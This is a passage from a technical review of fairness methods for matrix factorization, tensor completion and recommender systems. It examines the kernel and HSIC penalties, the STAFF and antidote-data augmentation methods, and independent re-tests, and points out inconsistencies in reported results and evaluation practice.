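The algorithm adds a multiple of $D^2$ to the PCA objective, finds a local solution, and raises the multiple until $D^2$ falls below a chosen tolerance. It guarantees at best a local optimum, and a perfectly fair projection may not exist. In one synthetic test, two groups had the same means and covariances, but one formed a single cloud and the other formed two separate clusters. The kernel constraint merged the groups, while an earlier method by Olfat and Aswani, which matches only means and covariances, left them visibly different.

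The results on census records with 97 features are less clear. The table shows averages over ten random splits, using ten factors. The accuracy and the parity gap come from a kernel classifier that predicts income.

| Projection | Variance kept | Accuracy | $D^2$ | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8% | 93.6% | 0.195 | 0.16 |
| Means and covariances matched | 15.5% | 91.7% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
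| Kernel distance, tolerance $10^{-3}$ | 18.7% | 92.8% | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Kernel distance, tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 15.5% | 86.4% | 0.003 | 0.07 |

With the looser tolerance, $D^2$ fell by 97%, but the parity gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. In data on German credit applicants, $D^2$ fell from 0.130 to 0.020 and the gap stayed at 0.12. A small kernel distance therefore did not prevent unequal predictions, which is consistent with the corrected bound. A classifier trained to predict income can rely on a jagged function that contributes little to $D^2$.

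The strict tolerance halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 7 points, a trade-off similar to that of covariance matching by Kleindessner and colleagues. The strict kernel method was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points in the variance it kept. The values of $D^2$ in the table exceed both tolerances, presumably because Lee and colleagues measured them on people not used for fitting.

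### Neural encoders and recommenders

Akbari and colleagues replace the linear projection with a series of neural networks. Their training loss lowers the HSIC between the output and the sensitive attribute while keeping the output dependent on the original data and, where available, the outcome. They argue that a single round of training would probably discard the weaker signals about the outcome, so they train gradually and realign the features between rounds. On text representations, their method kept more accuracy than earlier ones at every level of removal. The output is no longer a simple projection of the data, so its factors are harder to interpret.

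*Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) applies a Gaussian HSIC penalty in a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. The recommender learns a second set of factors intended to capture the sensitive information, and the method penalizes dependence between this set and the user factors instead of comparing the user factors with group labels directly. If the second set misses part of the group information, the user factors can retain that part without being penalized.

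## Adding data for groups with few observations

A penalty changes how a model uses its data, but it adds no information about a person with only three recorded ratings. Some methods therefore add artificial entries to the table before fitting. Ahn and colleagues designed one such method, STAFF (Sparse Tensor Augmentation For Fairness), to reduce both completion error and the gap between groups.

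### The absolute error gap

STAFF aims to reduce the difference between the groups' mean absolute errors on entries the model has not seen:

$$\text{MADE}=\left|\frac{1}{|\Omega_1|}\sum_{\alpha\in\Omega_1}|x_\alpha-\hat x_\alpha|-\frac{1}{|\Omega_2|}\sum_{\alpha\in\Omega_2}|x_\alpha-\hat x_\alpha|\right|.$$

Here $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are the hidden entries of the two groups. Unlike Yao and Huang's absolute unfairness, MADE takes absolute values before averaging, but it still ignores the direction of the errors. If a model predicts every disabled student's score 0.2 too low and every other student's 0.2 too high, MADE is zero.

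The average is also taken over entries, so a person with many hidden entries counts for more than a person with one.

### How STAFF works

STAFF gives every entity in the sensitive mode an artificial copy with more entries than the original. For a tensor of students, modules and exams, it works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary model to the recorded scores and keep the students' factor vectors.
2. For each student, find the $K$ other students with the highest neighbour scores.
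3. Start the copy with a random sample of the student's own recorded scores.
4. Sample some of the module–exam pairs in which the neighbours have scores, and add these cells to the copy.
5. Fill the added cells with predictions based on the average of the student's and the neighbours' factor vectors.
6. Refit the model to the original and copied students together, with a penalty that pulls each student's vector towards the copy's.

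The neighbour score in step 2 combines similarity of factors with difference of group:

$$s(i,j)=\gamma\cos(a_i,a_j)+(1-\gamma)\,d_{ij},$$

where $\cos(a_i,a_j)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two factor vectors, and $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the students belong to different groups and 0 otherwise. Suppose a disabled student has the factors (3, 4). One candidate neighbour, also disabled, has (4, 3), and another, who is not disabled, has (12, 5). The cosines are 0.96 and 0.862. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first candidate scores 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.862 + 0.1 = 0.875, so the student from the other group wins. At $\gamma=1$, the score ignores group and the first candidate wins.

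Being in the other group raises a candidate's rank as much as adding $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ to their cosine would. This bonus is 0.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma=0.5$, where any candidate from the other group with a positive cosine outranks everyone in the student's own group. At $\gamma=0.1$, the lowest value that Ahn and colleagues tried, the bonus is 9. Cosines can differ by at most 2, so all the neighbours then come from the other group if it has enough members.

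Step 5 is a compromise, because Ahn and colleagues argue that a prediction from the student's own vector would be poor for a minority student with few scores, while one from the neighbours alone might not resemble the student. In a CP model, predictions are linear in the student's vector, so the filled value is the average of the predictions for the student and the neighbours. If the model predicts 0.36 for the student in some cell and 0.78 for a single neighbour, the filled value is 0.57. The experiments used between 3 and 15 neighbours, so the student's own prediction had a weight of between 1/4 and 1/16 in the average.

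The refit minimizes

$$\sum_{\alpha}(x_\alpha-\hat x_\alpha)^2+\lambda\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2+\|C\|^2\right)+\mu\sum_i\|a_i-a_i^{*}\|^2,$$

where the first sum covers both recorded and artificial entries, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the factor matrices, and $a_i^{*}$ is the vector of student $i$'s copy. The last term explains how STAFF can help someone with few observations. An ordinary penalty pulls a poorly observed student's vector towards zero, while STAFF also pulls it towards a vector typical of similar students.

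For example, suppose a one-factor model is fitted to a student with a single recorded score of 0.8, on a module whose factor is 1. With a penalty weight of 1, ordinary fitting chooses the student's factor $a$ to minimize $(0.8-a)^2+a^2$ and predicts 0.4. If the penalty instead pulls $a$ towards a copy at 0.7, the prediction is 0.75. The correction depends on how accurate the copy is. With a copy at 0.2, the prediction would be 0.5.

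### The experiments

Ahn and colleagues used three tensors. One contains exam scores from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, with disability as the sensitive attribute. Another contains counts of crimes in Chicago by hour, area and type, which they used to compare the north of the city with the south.

| Data | Size of tensor | Recorded entries | Minority's share of entries | Entries per sensitive entity |
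|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 853 users × 2,964 artists × 1,586 times | 143,107 | 35% (women) | 168 |
| Open University | 3,248 students × 22 modules × 3 exams | 11,742 | 9% (disabled students) | 3.6 |
| Chicago crime | 24 hours × 77 areas × 32 crime types | 42,097 | 44% (north) | 547 |

Only the Open University data start with few observations per entity. The Chicago tensor is 71% full, so missing data is a problem there mainly in the versions where Ahn and colleagues kept only 10% or 5% of the minority's entries.

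They used 80% of the entries for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and fitted two base models at rank 10. One was the CP decomposition and the other was CoSTCo, a neural network that combines the factor vectors nonlinearly. They compared STAFF with five alternatives:

- a penalty on MADE itself;
- a penalty on the difference between the groups' average absolute predictions, which targets the score gap;
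- the kernel penalty of Kim and Gittens;
- random augmentation, which fills randomly chosen empty cells with the model's predictions;
- augmentation that favours entities with a large influence on accuracy.

They left out FATR because the kernel penalty had outperformed it, although that comparison tested FATR without its label columns.

The paper presents most of its results as plots of squared error against MADE. STAFF had the best trade-off between the two on every data set with both models. The kernel penalty unsurprisingly did worse, because it hides group membership instead of equalizing errors.

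The text gives figures for only two comparisons, both with the MADE penalty, which came second. Some of the percentages do not match the figures:

| Test | Measure | MADE penalty | STAFF | Stated change | Change from printed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University, CP | Squared error | 0.0380 | 0.0242 | −36% | −36% |
| Open University, CP | MADE | 0.0082 | 0.0037 | −59% | −55% |
| LastFM, CoSTCo | Squared error | 0.0431 | 0.047 | −6% | +9% |
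| LastFM, CoSTCo | MADE | 0.0092 | 0.0084 | −29% | −9% |

The LastFM error is probably a misprint for 0.0407, which would be 6% below the rival's figure. The two mismatches in MADE have no such obvious explanation. At least one figure in each row must be wrong. The abstract also gives the 59% as the method's largest improvement.

The Open University gaps are also too small to measure reliably. About 109 of the 1,174 test scores belong to disabled students. If STAFF's errors are roughly normal and equally large in both groups, chance alone would produce an average MADE of about 0.0075. Both reported gaps are near or below this level, and the paper does not mention repeated runs. The fall in squared error is much too large to be due to chance, so the test supports the accuracy claim far better than the fairness claim.

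Thinning makes this worse. Keeping 5% of the disabled students' entries leaves 55 scores, and if Ahn and colleagues thinned the data before splitting it, only five or six of those scores would be in the test set.

It is also unclear what the model had to distinguish in the LastFM test. Each recorded entry is a listen, coded as 1, and the paper does not mention adding zeros for music that people did not play. If the test covered only recorded listens, a model that always predicted 1 would have no error and no gap. The reported errors are well above zero, so the code may have added zeros.

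Ahn and colleagues also tuned STAFF more than the other methods. They chose the learning rate and $\lambda$ separately for every method, but for STAFF they also searched over $\mu$ and the number of neighbours. They do not explain how they set the weights of the other methods' penalties, and badly chosen weights could account for some of STAFF's advantage.

STAFF's settings $\mu$ and $\gamma$ were tested separately on LastFM and the Open University data. Error and MADE tended to rise when $\mu$ was very large or very small. For CP on the Open University data, the best values of $\mu$ were between 0.01 and 10, while CoSTCo did better with small values. Both measures were lowest when $\gamma$ was below 1, so choosing some neighbours from the other group helped.

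### Levelling down

Ahn and colleagues report that STAFF narrowed the gap by reducing both groups' errors, while the rival methods narrowed it by increasing both. They do not give the errors by group, but the Open University figures support part of this claim. With either STAFF or the MADE penalty, MADE is tiny compared with a typical error of more than 0.1, so the two groups' errors must be nearly equal. Since the overall error was much lower with STAFF, both groups' errors must have been lower too. The figures are not enough to tell whether the penalty left either group worse off than ordinary fitting would have.

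A gap penalty will probably fail on these data because, during fitting, it can compare only errors on training entries. The average student has about three training scores but ten factors, so the model can fit those three scores closely while predicting the student's other scores badly. Training errors may be similar for both groups, or even lower for the group with less data, when the completion errors are very different. If the majority's training error is lower, the model can satisfy the penalty by fitting the majority's training scores less well, without improving any prediction for the minority.

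Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that measuring fairness only by gaps between groups often leads to levelling down. They consider levelling down hardest to defend where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine. If a cancer test misses more cases in one group, making it miss more in the other helps nobody. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and can add to stigma. They do not rule it out in principle, but find that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify it.

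Their alternative is to set a minimum level of performance for every group, which in completion would mean a ceiling on each group's error. Suppose two groups have mean absolute errors of 0.10 and 0.14. Raising the first group's error to 0.14 would make MADE zero, but meeting a ceiling of 0.12 would require lowering the second group's error. The ceiling has to be achievable, however, and no method can guarantee that when a group has very few recorded entries.

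### Antidote data

STAFF adds entries to copies of existing people. An earlier approach adds artificial users, whose ratings change the item factors that everyone shares. Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, call these ratings "antidote data" because they adapted the technique from data poisoning, in which an attacker uses fake accounts to manipulate a recommender. A platform can add antidote data without changing its algorithm or its real users' ratings.

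In ordinary matrix factorization, film $j$'s vector is the solution of a penalized least-squares problem. With artificial users added, it becomes

$$v_j=S_j^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i}x_{ij}u_i+\sum_z\tilde x_{zj}\tilde u_z\Big),\qquad S_j=\sum_i u_iu_i^{\top}+\sum_z\tilde u_z\tilde u_z^{\top}+\lambda I,$$

where the sums over $i$ cover the real users who rated the film and those over $z$ cover the artificial ones. If the user vectors stay fixed, raising the artificial rating $\tilde x_{zj}$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves the film's vector by $\delta S_j^{-1}\tilde u_z$. This changes the film's predictions for all real users, so the method can calculate how each artificial rating affects any smooth measure of unfairness. It starts with arbitrary ratings, refits the model, adjusts the ratings in the direction that reduces unfairness, and repeats.

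For example, suppose there is one factor, every user's value on it is 1, and there is no penalty. The model then predicts 3 for a film with ten real ratings averaging 3. Adding one artificial rating of 5 raises the prediction to 35/11, or about 3.18. With 100 real ratings, it would rise only to about 3.02, so artificial ratings have the most influence on items with few real ratings.

Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 active MovieLens users and 1,000 popular films. Their groups were film genres, not groups of people, and they measured unfairness by the variance of the genres' mean squared errors. On held-out ratings, adding five artificial users reduced this variance from 0.0088 to 0.0035, while adding 50 reduced it to 0.0045. The error fell for every genre, and it fell most for documentaries and horror, which had started with the highest errors.

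It is less clear why adding a few artificial users should improve predictions for every genre. Their ratings constrain the film vectors much as a penalty on large factors does, so they may have reduced overfitting. A larger $\lambda$ might have achieved some of the same improvement, and comparing the result with ordinary models at several values of $\lambda$ would show how much.

Most of the optimized ratings were at the limits of the permitted range, 0 and 5. MovieLens uses a five-point scale, so no real user could give a 0. Rastegarpanah and colleagues used this pattern to develop a much faster method, which computes one artificial user with only extreme ratings and copies it as often as needed. For genres, this method lowered the variance only to 0.0055.

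Recommendations can change greatly even when overall error changes little. In a separate test, Rastegarpanah and colleagues used antidote data to make users' predicted ratings less polarized. Adding artificial users equal in number to 1% of the real users raised the root mean squared error on known ratings only from 0.80 to 0.83, but changed the top recommendation for 84% of users.

### Adding artificial users one at a time

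*FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses antidote data to reduce gaps between women and men. It adds artificial users one at a time, optimizing each user's ratings before adding the next. For each user, it keeps only the items with the largest optimized ratings, up to 200 in the main tests.

They tested it on simulated course ratings with observation bias and on Yelp reviews, using Yao and Huang's measures. The table gives value unfairness when there are 2% as many artificial users as real ones.

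| Method | Simulated courses | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.280 | 0.126 |
| Penalty on value unfairness | 0.252 | 0.123 |
| Artificial users with random ratings | 0.288 | 0.130 |
| Earlier antidote method | 0.226 | 0.117 |
| FairRoad | 0.199 | 0.102 |

FairRoad reduced value unfairness by 29% on the simulated data and 19% on Yelp. The root mean squared error rose only slightly, from 0.630 to 0.633 on the simulated data and from 0.697 to 0.698 on Yelp. Adding random ratings made the results slightly worse, so the improvement came from the choice of ratings, not just from having more of them.

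The average Yelp user in the data has rated 25 businesses, but an artificial user can rate 200. Adding 2% more users in this way can therefore increase the number of ratings by as much as 16%.

The evidence for the Yelp result is also limited. A gender-detection tool assigned a gender to only 1,316 of the 6,931 users, and if they were as active as the rest, the average business had about six ratings from them. Differences between women's and men's average errors on a business will then be mostly noise. Fang and colleagues also don't describe a held-out test set, so the method may have reduced unfairness only on the ratings used for fitting.

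Improving one measure sometimes worsened another. On the simulated data, artificial users designed to reduce overestimation unfairness raised non-parity from 0.041 to 0.057. Fang and colleagues therefore developed a version of the method that targets two measures at once. When the best adjustment for one measure would worsen the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each adjustment before adding them together. This version reduced overestimation unfairness from 0.144 to 0.108 and non-parity to 0.035.

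*Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favourable result for the antidote data method of Rastegarpanah and colleagues, tested on MovieLens with gender as the sensitive attribute. The paper compares the method with BPR, a form of matrix factorization trained to rank the films a user liked above the others. For lists of 20 films, antidote data lowered the hit rate from 0.277 to 0.266 and widened the gap between women and men in correct recommendations from 0.687 to 0.716. The gap was larger than under BPR at all five list lengths tested. However, the method was designed to equalize rating errors, while this test measured rankings.

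### Errors from invented entries

Antidote data do little for a user with three ratings. They can make the item factors suit the user's group better, but they add no evidence about that user's own tastes. STAFF changes the user's own vector, so it depends much more on whether the invented entries are correct.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on the first model to find neighbours. Ahn and colleagues avoid filling cells from a minority student's vector alone because it is based on few scores, but they use the same vector to decide which students are similar. The more poorly the first model represents a student, the less reliable that student's neighbours will be.

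The neighbours' influence also depends on the length of their vectors, which does not affect the cosine. In the earlier example, the student's vector (3, 4) has length 5 and the chosen neighbour's vector (12, 5) has length 13. Their average, (7.5, 4.5), is closer in direction to the neighbour's vector than to the student's. Ordinary penalties shrink the vectors of people with little data, so the average will tend to favour neighbours with more data.

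Drawing neighbours from the other group can introduce errors specific to the minority. Suppose disabled students do as well as others in coursework but worse in timed exams. Predictions based on non-disabled neighbours with similar coursework would then overestimate disabled students' exam results. MADE might not reveal this, because it ignores the direction of errors. But a college that used the predictions to decide who needed support would overlook some students who needed it.

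The artificial entries can also outnumber the real ones. For each copy of a student, Ahn and colleagues sample 30 entries from the original student and the neighbours, though it is unclear whether 30 is the total or the number from each source. Even if it is the total, the copies of 3,248 students would contain 97,440 entries, compared with about 9,400 real training scores. The refit weights real and artificial entries equally, so the factors for modules and exams would depend mainly on the first model's predictions. STAFF does keep the artificial entries out of the real students' rows, unlike the other two augmentation methods tested, which can write a wrong value into a cell that later appears in the test set.

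Chen and colleagues limit the number of invented entries, warning that too many would distort the data and reduce accuracy. Their method assumes that for every item a user in one group clicks on, users in the other group click on a similar item. It creates the similar item by adding a small change to the original item's vector, then retrains the model on a mixture of real and invented clicks. With BPR and lists of 20 films, the gap between the groups in correct recommendations fell from 0.687 to 0.656, and the hit rate fell from 0.277 to 0.272. On a larger LastFM data set, the gap fell from 0.645 to 0.583 with almost no loss of accuracy.

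The assumption is questionable where tastes really differ between women and men. The measure is also flawed because it uses counts instead of rates. For each item, it divides the difference between the numbers of women and men who receive a correct recommendation by the sum of those numbers. If there are three times as many men as women and both receive correct recommendations at the same rate, the gap is 0.5 instead of 0, so a lower value is not always fairer.

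Invented entries would be more trustworthy if they drew on information the model did not already have. *SimAug* (2025) adds interactions between users and items based on the similarity of their text descriptions, as measured by a pretrained language model. This can identify similar items that are rarely rated, even if no user has rated both. But an item's description is not direct evidence of what a particular user thinks of it, so for a user with three ratings, a few more real ratings would still be the most reliable addition.

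## Independent re-tests of fairness methods for recommenders

Most of the recommender results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, using data and measures they chose. Few people have independently re-run such methods under a single protocol. The results of these re-tests are less favourable, and some change direction from one data set to the next.

### Gender gaps under one protocol

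In the 2023 workshop paper *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues examined eight methods for making ranked lists fairer to users and failed to reproduce two of them. A year earlier, the same team had collected 15 methods, some for ranking and some for predicting ratings, and reproduced only eight.

They used the larger MovieLens collection, in which 28% of users are women, and a LastFM collection with 268 users, 42% of them women. They measured accuracy by NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of a list. A relevant item in position $j$ adds $1/\log_2(j+1)$ to the total, and NDCG is that total divided by the highest total possible for that user. If a user has one relevant film and it comes third, the NDCG is 0.5.

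The table shows accuracy and the gender gap before and after each correction. The gap is men's average NDCG minus women's, so a negative number means women got better recommendations.

| Correction and model | Films: NDCG | Films: gap | Music: NDCG | Music: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, matrix factorization with user and item levels | 0.112 → 0.051 | 0.017 → 0.001 | 0.287 → 0.114 | −0.095 → −0.060 |
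| Re-ranking, probabilistic matrix factorization | 0.119 → 0.056 | 0.013 → −0.002 | 0.200 → 0.071 | −0.062 → −0.027 |
| Resampling, FunkSVD factorization | 0.018 → 0.015 | 0.004 → 0.002 | 0.010 → 0.013 | −0.006 → −0.003 |
| Resampling, item neighbours | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.287 → 0.286 | −0.127 → −0.116 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods, sparse linear model | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.320 → 0.301 | −0.060 → 0.072 |
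| Independence constraint, latent block model | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.144 → 0.212 | −0.035 → −0.058 |

The re-ranking method that Li, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 reorders an existing recommender's lists to keep the accuracy gap within a limit. Boratto and colleagues call it the only method that reduced unfairness consistently across data sets and attributes, but it cut accuracy by more than half for both factorization models. If every user counts equally, women's NDCG on the film data fell from about 0.100 to 0.050 under the first model, and men's from 0.117 to 0.051. This levelled accuracy down far more than equality required, since lowering only the men's lists to the women's level would have left the average at 0.100.

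On the music data, the same model's absolute gap shrank but its relative gap grew. Women's recommendations were about 38% better than men's before re-ranking and about 68% better afterwards. Halving everyone's accuracy also halves the absolute gap, so a smaller absolute gap alone is poor evidence of fairness.

Resampling, which balances the groups in the training data, had the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It narrowed the gap modestly on both data sets for all three models tested, usually with little loss of accuracy. But balancing does not help every kind of recommender. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) balanced the genders in the data used to fine-tune a language model for recommendation. The share of users whose top ten recommendations contained a correct item fell from 12.47% to 11.32%, and the gender gap in that share rose from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage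 points.

On the film data, the independence constraint halved accuracy and narrowed the gender gap. On the music data, it raised accuracy by almost half and widened the gap. Balanced neighbourhoods slightly widened men's advantage on films, and on music they turned an advantage for women into a larger one for men. The music data covers only 268 listeners, so some of these changes could be noise. Boratto and colleagues also tried re-ranking and resampling on models from the other papers, but neither method transferred well.

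### The same re-ranking with different groups

Rahmani, Dehghan and their co-authors had tested the same re-ranking method in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), using eight data sets and six recommenders, two of which were matrix factorization models. On average, the accuracy gap between groups fell by 42% and overall accuracy, measured by NDCG, rose by 4%.

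In one version, the advantaged group was the most active 5% of users, as in the original study. In the other, it was the 20% of users with the most popular items in their profiles. The table gives changes for lists of ten. A positive gap means the advantaged group got better recommendations.

| Data and model | Active users: NDCG | Active users: gap | Popular tastes: NDCG | Popular tastes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
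| Epinions, weighted factorization | 0.0235 → 0.0255 | 0.0360 → 0.0171 | 0.0235 → 0.0240 | 0.0196 → 0.0162 |
| Epinions, Poisson factorization | 0.0321 → 0.0364 | 0.0453 → 0.0148 | 0.0321 → 0.0332 | 0.0244 → 0.0171 |
| LastFM, weighted factorization | 0.0319 → 0.0367 | 0.0188 → 0.0017 | 0.0319 → 0.0334 | 0.0168 → 0.0075 |
| LastFM, Poisson factorization | 0.0372 → 0.0372 | −0.0119 → −0.0119 | 0.0372 → 0.0361 | 0.0141 → 0.0004 |

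On Epinions, a product review site, changing the definition of the groups cut the improvement in the gap from 67% to 30% under Poisson factorization. On LastFM, the same change raised it from zero to 97%. The most active listeners on LastFM were already getting worse recommendations than everyone else, so the method had nothing to correct until the groups changed.

Group size explains much of the gain in accuracy. When 95% of users count as disadvantaged, improving their recommendations raises average accuracy even if accuracy falls sharply for the other 5%. With weighted factorization on LastFM, NDCG fell by 23% for active users and rose by 18% for the others. This effect doesn't occur when the disadvantaged group is the 28% of MovieLens users who are women. But group size doesn't explain why accuracy halved for both women and men in the later benchmark, so the two tests probably also implemented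 the method differently.

Rahmani and Dehghan's test was more realistic than the original in one respect, because their version of the method used relevance estimated from the training data. They list the original method among those that assume access to the correct answers when re-ranking, which no working recommender has.

### Penalties for popular and unpopular items

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models*, Nehzati (2026) re-tested two penalties based on those of Kamishima and colleagues and of Yao and Huang, using BPR matrix factorization as the base model. The thesis grouped items rather than people. The most popular items that together account for 80% of interactions formed the "head", and the rest formed the "tail".

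This change of groups also required changing one of the methods. Yao and Huang compare women's and men's errors on the same item, which is impossible when each item belongs to only one group, so the thesis penalizes the difference between the mean squared errors of head and tail items. Its independence penalty is the usual squared difference between the two groups' average scores.

Nehzati chose the strength of each correction to give the tail as much exposure as possible while losing no more than 1% of NDCG. These are the results for lists of ten, on 100,000 MovieLens ratings and on records of games played through the online store Steam:

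| Method | Films: NDCG | Films: tail's share of lists | Games: NDCG | Games: tail's share of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.142 | 28.2% | 0.278 | 11.8% |
| Independence penalty | 0.148 | 28.4% | 0.275 | 14.6% |
| Error penalty | 0.148 | 29.0% | 0.282 | 13.5% |
| ElasticRank (re-ranking) | 0.142 | 49.5% | 0.274 | 14.1% |
| P-MMF (re-ranking) | 0.141 | 49.4% | 0.208 | 32.6% |

On the film data, re-ranking gave the tail nearly half of all recommendations with almost no loss of accuracy, while the penalties barely changed its share. On the games data, the penalties did best among the methods that stayed within the 1% limit. P-MMF gave the tail a much larger share but lost a quarter of its accuracy. When Nehzati replaced factorization with a neural model that processes each user's history in sequence, the penalties generally gave the tail more exposure than re-ranking did on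 the film data too.

Even in the best admissible result on games, only 15% of the recommendations came from the tail, which contains 90% of the catalogue. Every run used the same random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance.

### Rating error and ranking quality

Some methods look good or bad depending on whether a test measures predicted ratings or ranked lists. Suppose a user would rate two films 4 and 3. A model that predicts 3.4 and 3.6 has a total squared error of 0.72 but ranks the films in the wrong order. A model that predicts 5.5 and 4.0 has a total squared error of 3.25 but ranks them correctly.

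On MovieLens, antidote data lowered rating errors in the inventors' test but worsened ranked lists in the test by Chen and colleagues.

The benchmark by Boratto and colleagues contains another likely example. FunkSVD, which learns by fitting known ratings, reached an NDCG of 0.018 on the films, less than a sixth of the scores of the other two factorization models. Its loss ignores the films a user has not rated, but those are the films a recommender has to choose from. Adding a fairness penalty to such a model can even out rating errors without making anyone's recommendations useful.

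### Score gaps and quality gaps

Equal scores do not imply equally good recommendations. Adding 1 to every score for women creates a large score gap, but no woman's recommendation list changes because her items stay in the same order.

Boratto and colleagues measured gaps between groups in both scores and accuracy, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups' distributions for scores. On the music data, this distance was 0.012 for the factorization model with user and item levels and 0.067 for a model based on similar users. Yet women's advantage in NDCG was about the same under both, at 0.095 and 0.110. For FunkSVD on the same data, resampling halved the accuracy gap but increased the score distance from 0.107 to 0.119.

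Another indirect measure is whether the factors reveal a user's group. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) compared how well classifiers could predict users' gender or age group from a model's internal vectors and from its recommendations. They used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

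One of their two tests on recommendations guesses a user's group without a neural network. It computes the minority group's share of each item's interactions, then bases the guess on the median share in the user's list. If women's lists are full of films that mostly women watch, the guess will usually be right.

Making the group harder to detect from the vectors did make recommendations more similar across groups. But a model's rank on the first measure did not reliably predict its rank on the second. The experiments used neural autoencoders on MovieLens and simulated data, so the results may not hold for matrix factorization. They still cast doubt on ranking factorization methods only by a classifier's accuracy on the factors, as Kim and Gittens did for their kernel penalty.

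### Tuning and data filtering

Fairness methods often affect results less than decisions unrelated to fairness do. In Nehzati's tests with lists of five films, NDCG was 10% higher with the error penalty (0.158, up from 0.144), but the tail's share rose only from 28.6% to 28.9%. A penalty that hardly changes exposure is unlikely to improve accuracy that much. Its code came from a separate software library, so differences in training may explain the gain.

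The rows that exceed the 1% limit raise a similar doubt. The search for P-MMF's settings included a fairness weight of zero, which should presumably have returned lists close to the originals. P-MMF's apparent loss of a quarter of the accuracy on games may therefore just be the result of poorly chosen settings.

Said and Bellogín (2026) write in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* that weak baselines and insufficient tuning are known to cause misleading claims of progress. Rahmani and Dehghan used default settings for their base models, so insufficient tuning also weakens their comparisons between models.

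Filtering can affect results more than tuning. When Farnadi and colleagues repeated Yao and Huang's filtering of the film ratings, they got about 300 more films, and value unfairness without any penalty was 0.16 higher. That difference is about 15 times the largest reduction the value penalty achieved in either study, although differences in test procedures may also have contributed.

Removing rarely used items also changes the groups when popularity defines them. In Nehzati's data, the most popular games (the head) made up 7.0% of the full Steam catalogue but 10.3% of the filtered one, because the filter removes only unpopular games, so the test excludes the items most in need of exposure.

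According to the thesis, only film ratings of 4 or more count as positive, but it reports 99,287 positive interactions out of 100,000 ratings. Rahmani and Dehghan report the same number for this collection and mention no such threshold, so the thesis's positive interactions probably include low ratings.

Filtering out inactive users and rare items may make fairness methods in general look more effective than they are on unfiltered data. Across the eight data sets of Rahmani and Dehghan, re-ranking reduced the gap more where users and items had more interactions on average, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. Filtering raises these averages. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) trains recommenders on filtered data, then tests them on both filtered data and a sample of the unfiltered data. The same design could be used to check whether filtering inflates the results of fairness methods.

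### Differences in evaluation practice

The studies use different fairness measures. The eight papers whose methods Boratto and colleagues benchmarked used at least five, although six of the eight papers used the same MovieLens collection. The full journal article on the benchmark, *Practical perspectives of consumer fairness in recommendation* (2023), says this makes it hard to choose a method for practical use.

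*Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* explains why fairness measures from classification are hard to apply to recommenders. Equal opportunity, for example, requires the same true positive rate in every group. In a recommender, this rate depends on the fixed length of the list and on how many relevant items each user has. With ten recommendations, a user with two relevant films can see both, but a user with 40 can see at most a quarter of them. If women and men differ in how many films they have rated, a gap can appear even when the recommender serves both equally well.

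The survey also leaves out methods that group users by activity, which it classes as part of the older problem of users with little data. The re-ranking method of Li, Chen and colleagues is one of these, but both re-tests treat it as a fairness method.

Average differences between groups can also miss large differences within them. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) compared nine existing measures of fairness to users and found that a recommender can look very fair to groups while being much less fair to individuals.

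### Methods without an independent test

No independent study has used a common protocol to re-run Fairer-NMF, the group-loss framework of Buet-Golfouse and Utyagulov, FATR with its label columns, the kernel penalty for CP decomposition, STAFF or FairRoad. The outside evidence on FATR's overlap penalty and the kernel penalty comes from researchers with competing methods, who have less reason to tune these two well.

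Outside researchers have made more use of Yao and Huang's penalties, but Farnadi and colleagues and Fang and colleagues also used their tests on women and men to promote new methods. Nehzati had no method to promote, but changed both the groups and the error penalty.

The main venue for such work is the reproducibility track of RecSys, the leading conference on recommenders. Said and Bellogín reviewed all 51 papers in the track from 2020 to 2025. None reproduces the penalties of Kamishima and colleagues or of Yao and Huang, or the antidote data method. One of the few on fairness, *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2024), covers five data sets and 16 recommenders, but its five authors also invented the method they re-tested.
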